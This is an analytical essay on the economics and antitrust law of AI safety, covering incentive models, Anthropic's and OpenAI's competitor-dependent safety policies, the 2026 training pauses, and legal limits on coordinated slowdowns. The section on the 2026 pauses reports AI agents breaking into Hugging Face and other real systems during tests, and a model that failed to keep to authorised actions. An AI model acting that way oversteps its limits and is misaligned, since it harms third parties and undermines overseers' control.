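Customers also find safety hard to judge, and Anderson's explanation of insecure software applies here too: buyers won't pay extra for care they can't see. This matters most when profit margins are thin. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. If a developer charges $1.10 for an answer that costs $1 to produce, a similar overhead would raise the cost to $1.20 and turn a 10-cent profit into a 10-cent loss. The developer could raise its price, but customers who don't notice the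 monitoring might move to a rival without it.

An accident may also put customers off AI in general. Suppose one would cost each of the industry's five developers £200 million in lost sales. The developer that would cause it won't spend more than £200 million on prevention, even though preventing it would save the industry £1 billion.

### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how some of these forces combine when one AI provider serves several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot to answer customers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much further training to pay for, and chooses how much to sell.

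If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays, through fines or a damaged reputation. The provider pays nothing directly, but it can charge a higher fee for a safer model. An agency's cost per sale is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the extra cost of accidents without further training. The agency collects k examples for safety training and the provider collects n. The power ρ is below 1 because the provider's general examples help less than the agency's own, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents.

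If β is 1 and the provider does nothing, the agency's total accident cost is inversely proportional to k, the number of examples it collects. Suppose that cost is £1,000,000/k and each example costs £100. The sum of the two costs is lowest at 100 examples, which cost £10,000 and leave £10,000 of accident costs. If fines quadruple the cost of each accident, the agency collects 200 examples.

The provider's safety work replaces work the agency would otherwise do itself. With ρ = 1/2, about 2,500 examples from the provider improve safety as much as 50 of the agency's own, so the agency collects 50 instead of 100 and the chatbot is no safer than before. It becomes safer only once the provider's examples improve safety more than the 100 the agency would have collected alone.

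Competition between agencies has two effects on how much training each one pays for. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies whose services are partial substitutes (halfway between unrelated and identical), with no training by the provider. Amounts are scaled so that each agency chooses 100 when there are two.

| Number of agencies | What each chooses | What would maximise the industry's profit | What would maximise profit plus travellers' gains |
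|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

Each agency chooses more safety than would maximize the agencies' combined profit, because lower accident costs let it take sales from the others. But each agency chooses less safety as the number of agencies grows, because it sells less and has fewer accidents to prevent. So Tsoy's finding is that competition raises safety spending above the level that is most profitable for the industry, which doesn't mean that products are safer in a market with more firms. The last column also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to travellers.

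The provider may do too little training because it gets only part of the benefit. If its flat subscription fee captures half of what the agencies gain, and ρ is again 1/2, the provider collects a quarter as many examples as would be best for the whole industry. The agencies would gladly pay it to do more, but each negotiates separately and none wants to pay for training that also helps its rivals. If the agencies are still paying for their own training, they make up the difference at a higher cost, but if they have stopped, any shortfall makes the product less safe.

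Tsoy finds that moving part of the agencies' existing liability for accidents to the provider changes nothing except the fee, which rises to cover it. Additional liability increases safety if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the additional liability mainly makes the whole business less profitable, and everybody may invest less.

### Several providers

The main model has one provider, so it is of little use for understanding rivalry between developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An appendix extends it to several providers, but the extension needs an obstacle that makes it difficult for customers to switch. This could be the systems a customer has built around one model, or a rival's lack of spare chips. Without such an obstacle, providers with equally good models end up in the price war described in the section on training costs, and a provider that had spent £1 million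 on safety training would never recover it.

Tsoy argues that when there are switching costs, competition lowers the providers' fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. Customers can bargain harder because they have an alternative, but the provider still gets the same share of any extra value it creates. This result seems to hold only if each provider has as many customers as the single provider had. If two providers split the customers evenly, each has half as many fees to cover its training costs, and in the scenario above it would collect a quarter as many examples.

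The appendix also suggests assigning customers to providers at random before negotiations begin. A provider then can't win customers by being safer, so this setup leaves out the main way competition between developers could improve safety. The appendix is therefore better evidence that some switching costs are necessary to pay for safety than that rivalry between developers has no effect on safety.

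Tsoy considers only everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) took a broader and more pessimistic view in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, arguing that companies' incentives to develop AI responsibly may already be too weak and that competition could weaken them further. The result would be a collective-action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each gains by being less careful itself. They were unsure whether this would happen with other numbers of developers or other kinds of systems.

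The two papers reach different conclusions about competition largely because they make different assumptions about who is harmed. An agency whose chatbot gives bad advice loses customers to its rivals, so competition can make it more careful. But if a model helps somebody make a weapon, most of the victims have no dealings with the developer, and competition mainly puts developers that spend time preventing such misuse at a disadvantage.

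### Policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies both refer to their competitors' conduct. Anthropic originally promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It replaced this promise in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy.

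Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations.

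| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | "Meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay until it can |
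| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The third commitment puts in writing how one firm's good practice spreads to others.

None of the three commits Anthropic to a delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the contest models predict the deepest cuts in safety. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. It still plans to take some measures regardless of what others do, such as maintaining safeguards against helping people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, and publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in version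 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

The old commitment gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, since doing so could have forced it into expensive safeguards or a pause, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. But the post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version described the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy as massive. That seems right, since a pause that depends on competitors offers no protection when competition makes pausing hardest.

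OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and no comparable protection. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and provide evidence that it has done so.

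OpenAI's announcement of the clause in April 2025 was blunter, saying that the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework focused on this statement.

The full conditions are stricter than the announcement suggests. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 out of 100 and a rival releases a similar model at 40. OpenAI could go no lower than 41, because it would have to remain more protective than the rival. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't respond by going lower. Two such developers can't keep lowering each other's safeguards indefinitely, but one careless developer could lower the permitted level for all the others to just above its own.

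The condition about overall risk matters more. If anyone can already get dangerous instructions from the rival's model, a second source may add little risk. The argument is weaker for damage that grows with use, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems, because a second model with weak safeguards could do as much damage as the first.

Both policies also require evidence about competitors that outsiders may not have. In November 2026 OpenAI complained that it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI had begun rewriting its framework in August, so its clause may change.

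### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI then paused some of the work in which models could run code or use the internet. On 7 August OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra, a forthcoming model, because its tests suggested that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework.

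OpenAI also stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused this training for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy, and held back its largest planned run. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. Other work had no fixed date for resuming. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that however long it took to meet the new requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

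A broader pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. The Wall Street Journal then reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to authorised actions.

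After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. By then it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems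 in its internal systems.

### What the delays cost

OpenAI said that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and cited this as a reason for common standards. Neither Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) nor People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quantifies this disadvantage. OpenAI had a reason to emphasise the disadvantage, since it was asking competitors to accept the same restrictions.

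A count of lost customers would be a poor measure so soon. When a developer pauses training, its current models stay on sale, so customers notice nothing until the next model is late. Shelving a finished model is a more direct test, because customers who would have bought GPT-6.1 Astra in October had to stay with an older model or switch to a competitor. But their choices would also depend on what competitors released at the same time.

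Releasing its next model six weeks late would cost Anthropic roughly $1.5 billion if that model would increase sales by 20%. That is a little over 2% of its annualized revenue, which was about $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The cost would be higher if some customers left permanently, and lower if they waited or if Anthropic made up the time later. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It is also nearly as long as the most capable model typically keeps its lead, which is seven weeks.

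Investors didn't seem worried. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had gone public only 11 days earlier, and investors may have been responding to other news. Still, such a large rise would be surprising if many investors believed that a six-week delay would make Anthropic lose the market.

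### Were the pauses voluntary?

Most of the pauses followed incidents after which carrying on would have hurt the developer's business. After its agents had attacked one company, OpenAI risked lawsuits, angry customers and new restrictions if they attacked another. Both developers were also under growing public scrutiny. These pauses show that a developer will accept a delay once a failure is public, but they are poor evidence that it would do so for a danger only its staff knew about.

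OpenAI said that its changes in August were not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach. The pause in work on Astra gives this some support, because it followed an internal assessment of what the model could do. The pause was also consistent with OpenAI's written framework, which committed it to having safeguards in place during the development of any model at the critical level. But the breach had happened only weeks before, and nobody can say whether OpenAI would have applied the rule as strictly without it.

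Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence of voluntary restraint. The company's policy on competitors hardly seemed to require the delay, since Amodei described a field in which nobody is far ahead. A month earlier, thezvi took its share prospectus to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did, but it then announced the delay without waiting for an agreement.

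Other things made the delay easier. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion by selling shares, and OpenAI had recently paused training too, which reduced the risk that Anthropic would fall behind its closest rival. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that called for mandatory testing and for regulators with the power to block unsafe models, and the delay made that request more persuasive. It covered only the first stage of training for one model, so Anthropic could keep selling and improving its existing models.

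Anthropic may face a harder test in January, because Amodei said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. If OpenAI has released a much better model by then, extending the delay will hurt Anthropic more than the first six weeks did.

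## What antitrust law can change about the contest

Anthropic could extend its delay in January more easily if OpenAI agreed to wait too, but an agreement between competitors to hold back products may be illegal. Antitrust law also affects safety indirectly. It can keep a market open, so that a developer loses less when a rival launches first, and it can restrict how companies win, for example by stopping a leader from using exclusive contracts to shut others out.

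Antitrust law doesn't require companies to test their models. A company that becomes dominant by releasing an attractive but untested product hasn't broken the Sherman Act. If the law stops it from buying exclusive distribution, it may even spend the money on releasing its next model sooner.

### Keeping the market open

In the simple contest between two equal firms, safety was 2/(2 + r·g), where r is decisiveness and g is the gap between the winner's and the loser's market shares.

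A ban on exclusive contracts mainly reduces g. Suppose half of all customers get their model through one distributor and two developers split the other half evenly. An exclusive contract gives the winner 75% of the market, so at r = 1 each developer chooses 80% safety. If the distributor has to offer both models and 60% of its customers use the favoured one, the winner has 55% of the market, and safety rises to 95%.

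Interoperability, the ability of competing products to work together, also reduces g, because two suppliers may survive in a market that would otherwise have tipped to one.

Data sharing, as in the Google remedies, helps a loser come back, which shortens the winner's dominance. That makes firms more careful if an accident would also destroy a business they already have. Suppose that business is worth £2 billion and the winner of the whole market earns £1 billion a year. At r = 1, shortening dominance from ten years to two raises safety from 74% to 86%.

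Merger control can shorten dominance too, by preventing a leader from buying the company most likely to displace it. But it may also prevent the loser from selling itself to the winner, and a start-up with no buyer has more reason to gamble. In the simple contest at r = 1, safety is 67% if the loser gets nothing and 77% if it can sell itself to the winner for a fifth of the prize.

### A closer race may be a faster one

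Customers who can switch in an afternoon will also respond more to small differences in quality, so r may rise as g falls. If interoperability halves g from 1 to 0.5 but doubles r from 1 to 2, safety stays at 67%. If r more than doubles, safety falls.

Data sharing can help a distant follower catch up with the leader, so the leader can no longer take its time. Blocking a merger can leave three competitors instead of two, which lowers safety from 67% to 60% in the simple contest.

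These measures are therefore most likely to help safety in a market that would otherwise tip, where g can fall a long way. If rivals already have similar shares, g is low and the measures can't reduce it much further. Lower prices and more choice may still justify them, but an authority shouldn't assume that they will also make developers more careful.

### Acting before a market tips

The D.C. Circuit decided the Microsoft case three years after the government sued and more than six years after the first conduct at issue. The court considered three years quick, but remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". By the time a court rules, innovation may have made the conduct obsolete without undoing the harm, and the court has to restore competition in a market that keeps changing. The D.C. Circuit still saw value in enforcement, because other companies learn from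 rulings what they may do, and the threat of private damages deters some of them.

In the two-product model, a compatibility remedy can fail if it comes too late. Suppose an authority makes products A and B largely compatible, which reduces a/t from 1.5 to 0.5. If it acts when A has 60% of users, A's lead shrinks or, at worst, existing users stay put and B keeps its 40%. If it acts after A has won every user, even the user who most prefers B gains only half of t by switching, so any switching cost above that keeps all existing users with A. B may also have closed by then.

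Antitrust officials had this danger in mind in 2024. Bloomberg's *Big Tech's Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024) reports that in April the head of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warned of an "interconnected web" of partnerships between AI developers and the largest technology companies. In July the CMA, the European Commission, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint statement on generative AI. They worried about control of scarce inputs such as chips and about large companies extending their power through such partnerships, and they wanted to deal with these risks before the harm became irreversible.

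The statement favoured fair dealing, interoperability and choice. It also promised to scrutinise closely any claim that interoperability would require sacrificing privacy or security. That is sensible, because a dominant firm can easily use security as an excuse. But a developer may have a good reason to keep an untested outside tool away from an agent that can spend money, so authorities need enough technical knowledge to distinguish real security concerns from excuses.

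In a 2023 paper, Vipra and Korinek proposed dividing the work between antitrust authorities and regulators. Antitrust authorities would keep the market open to challengers and prevent a dominant developer from extending its power to the businesses that use its models. Regulators would set standards, including safety standards, for the most capable models, because developers with few competitors would face less pressure from the market. The regulators' standards matter more for safety, since a testing rule works whether or not the market tips toward one developer and doesn't require proof of a monopoly.

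*Monopolization in Generative AI Market* warns that the winners may be companies that already dominate the markets AI depends on, rather than the most innovative developers. Its proposals include limits on supplier deals and mandatory disclosure of training results. Disclosure would shorten technical leads by making copying easier, but it would also help the least careful developers.

### The case for waiting

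*A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) compares early antitrust intervention to the arrests in the film *Minority Report*, in which police detain people for crimes they haven't yet committed. Barnett argues that leaders in digital markets often fall suddenly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone and Android appeared. He finds that AI developers usually work with several large platforms on non-exclusive terms. In his view, these partnerships give new developers money and computing power they couldn't otherwise get, so blocking them might reduce competition.

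His evidence on partnerships is a good reason not to treat every investment as a takeover. The history of phones is less reassuring, because one change of leader doesn't mean the next leader will be easy to displace. After Nokia and BlackBerry lost their positions, the market settled on Apple and Android.

Mistaken intervention can also do harm that nobody notices. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) argues that legal uncertainty does this kind of harm, mainly by leading companies to narrow, delay or abandon joint projects.

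An authority has options between doing nothing and breaking up a company. A one-year limit on exclusive contracts does little harm if the market would have stayed competitive anyway, and the authority can lift it later. A forced sale is much harder to undo and needs stronger evidence.

### What authorities have done

So far, authorities have investigated AI companies more than they have restructured them. FTC staff published a study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2025. In March, the CMA decided it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft hadn't gained control of OpenAI. In the Google search case, the Justice Department asked for advance notice of any investment Google made in an AI company. Barnett considers this request far beyond normal merger rules.

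The most concrete measures concern distribution, including the Google remedies, which cover Gemini, and Italy's order suspending WhatsApp's rules against rival chatbots. Among more general changes, the European Commission adopted guidance on how dominant companies exclude rivals, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), and overhauled its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

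Customers have also sued. Reuters' *Klage* describes an October 2025 complaint that Microsoft's exclusive cloud contract with OpenAI had raised ChatGPT's price and restricted the computing power available for it. By then OpenAI had begun buying computing power from Google. The contract had loosened before any court could rule on it, which is the problem the D.C. Circuit described.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

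Antitrust law may forbid the agreement that would most directly reduce the pressure on safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal "per se", which means that courts condemn them without considering any justification.

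In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that a joint pause might fall into the second group, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce. He discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which outsiders test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and other developers stop work on similar models until the problem is fixed. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit to pausing.

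| Arrangement | Risk under Section 1 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One developer pauses alone | Very low | There is no agreement |
| Developers share details of attacks and model weaknesses | Low | The information is technical and not about prices or plans |
| Each developer hires the same auditor, whose findings can trigger pauses | Moderate | One company's failed test can hold back another's product |
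| Developers sign an agreement to pause together | High | A court may see it as a limit on output |
| Developers obey a law that requires a pause | Very low | Obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Rivals will trust each other more during a pause if they have promised to stop, agreed to inspections and set penalties for cheating. But these commitments also make the pause legally dangerous, because they are the best evidence of an agreement.

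Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI differently, because its worst risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside the transaction. Even so, a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

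David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law already protects restrictions that are part of a legitimate collaboration. A pause can increase output on average. Suppose an accident would close the industry for five years, and a two-month pause makes it five percentage points less likely. The pause would then save an average of three months of output and lose two. However, it would be difficult to prove the five-point reduction to a judge.

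Companies can reduce their antitrust risk by agreeing on less. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a joint promise to slow development with joint funding of safety research, after which each company sets its own timetable. Joint funding is much easier to defend, but it does less to ease the fear that a rival will launch first.

Companies may also watch and respond to each other without making an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can sometimes sustain restraint if each quickly sees what the other does. Outside evaluators could supply that information by publishing whether a developer has paused. Their reports would have to be limited, because details about rivals' unreleased models could raise antitrust concerns.

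### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition, and its examples include limits on "technical development". A joint slowdown in developing foundation models closely fits that description. But companies can justify an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

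A two-month pause after a failed test might meet these conditions. An open-ended promise to go slower probably wouldn't, because nobody could show it was necessary. The consumer condition is also a problem, since a pause may mainly protect people who never use the product.

The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on reducing emissions, they agreed not to go beyond the legal requirements, Clubic reports. AI developers that share a safety standard should therefore treat it as a minimum that each remains free to exceed.

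### The 2026 proposals

In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked for government support for a global slowdown. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with other governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, which required no agreement with any other party. Amodei thought the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" for the coordination, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

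Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the subscribers treat the essay, the other leaders' public replies and the July statement as evidence of a deal to slow down. They don't object to one company slowing down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

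The subscribers have to prove that an agreement existed. Altman replied that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, but he named no model, date or limit on training. The subscribers may also struggle to show that they received a worse product. The Legal 500 reports that a judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default contracts had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed.

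Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI, though, has said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google need no waiver. Officials have been sceptical of an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern.

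A much narrower bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays a report that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. The proposal would help companies warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but it wouldn't let them agree to stop training.

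Official guidance is another option. In 2014 the US agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and they could say the same about sharing information on flaws in AI models. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and began asking for views on new ones in February 2026. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of unnamed experts opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competitors. Guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers, though a court might find it persuasive.

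The White House accord of 29 September probably raises few antitrust problems by itself. Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, voluntarily accepted internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. If each company runs its own controls, the companies haven't agreed to produce less. But the president's signature wouldn't exempt a side deal on release dates from antitrust law. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' approval of a scheme gave no immunity unless Congress had authorised it.

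A law would avoid this problem because developers can obey it without making an agreement with their rivals. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, according to his post quoted in HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). If the same limit applied to every developer, none would fall behind a domestic rival by obeying it, though foreign developers might still gain.

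Ferguson's concern about moats also applies to legislation. If compliance costs £50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with £50 billion, but half for a start-up with £100 million. A law that applied only above a certain level of capability or training cost would spare most small companies. It would still protect the leaders from a new developer trying to reach the frontier, unless that developer could raise the extra money.
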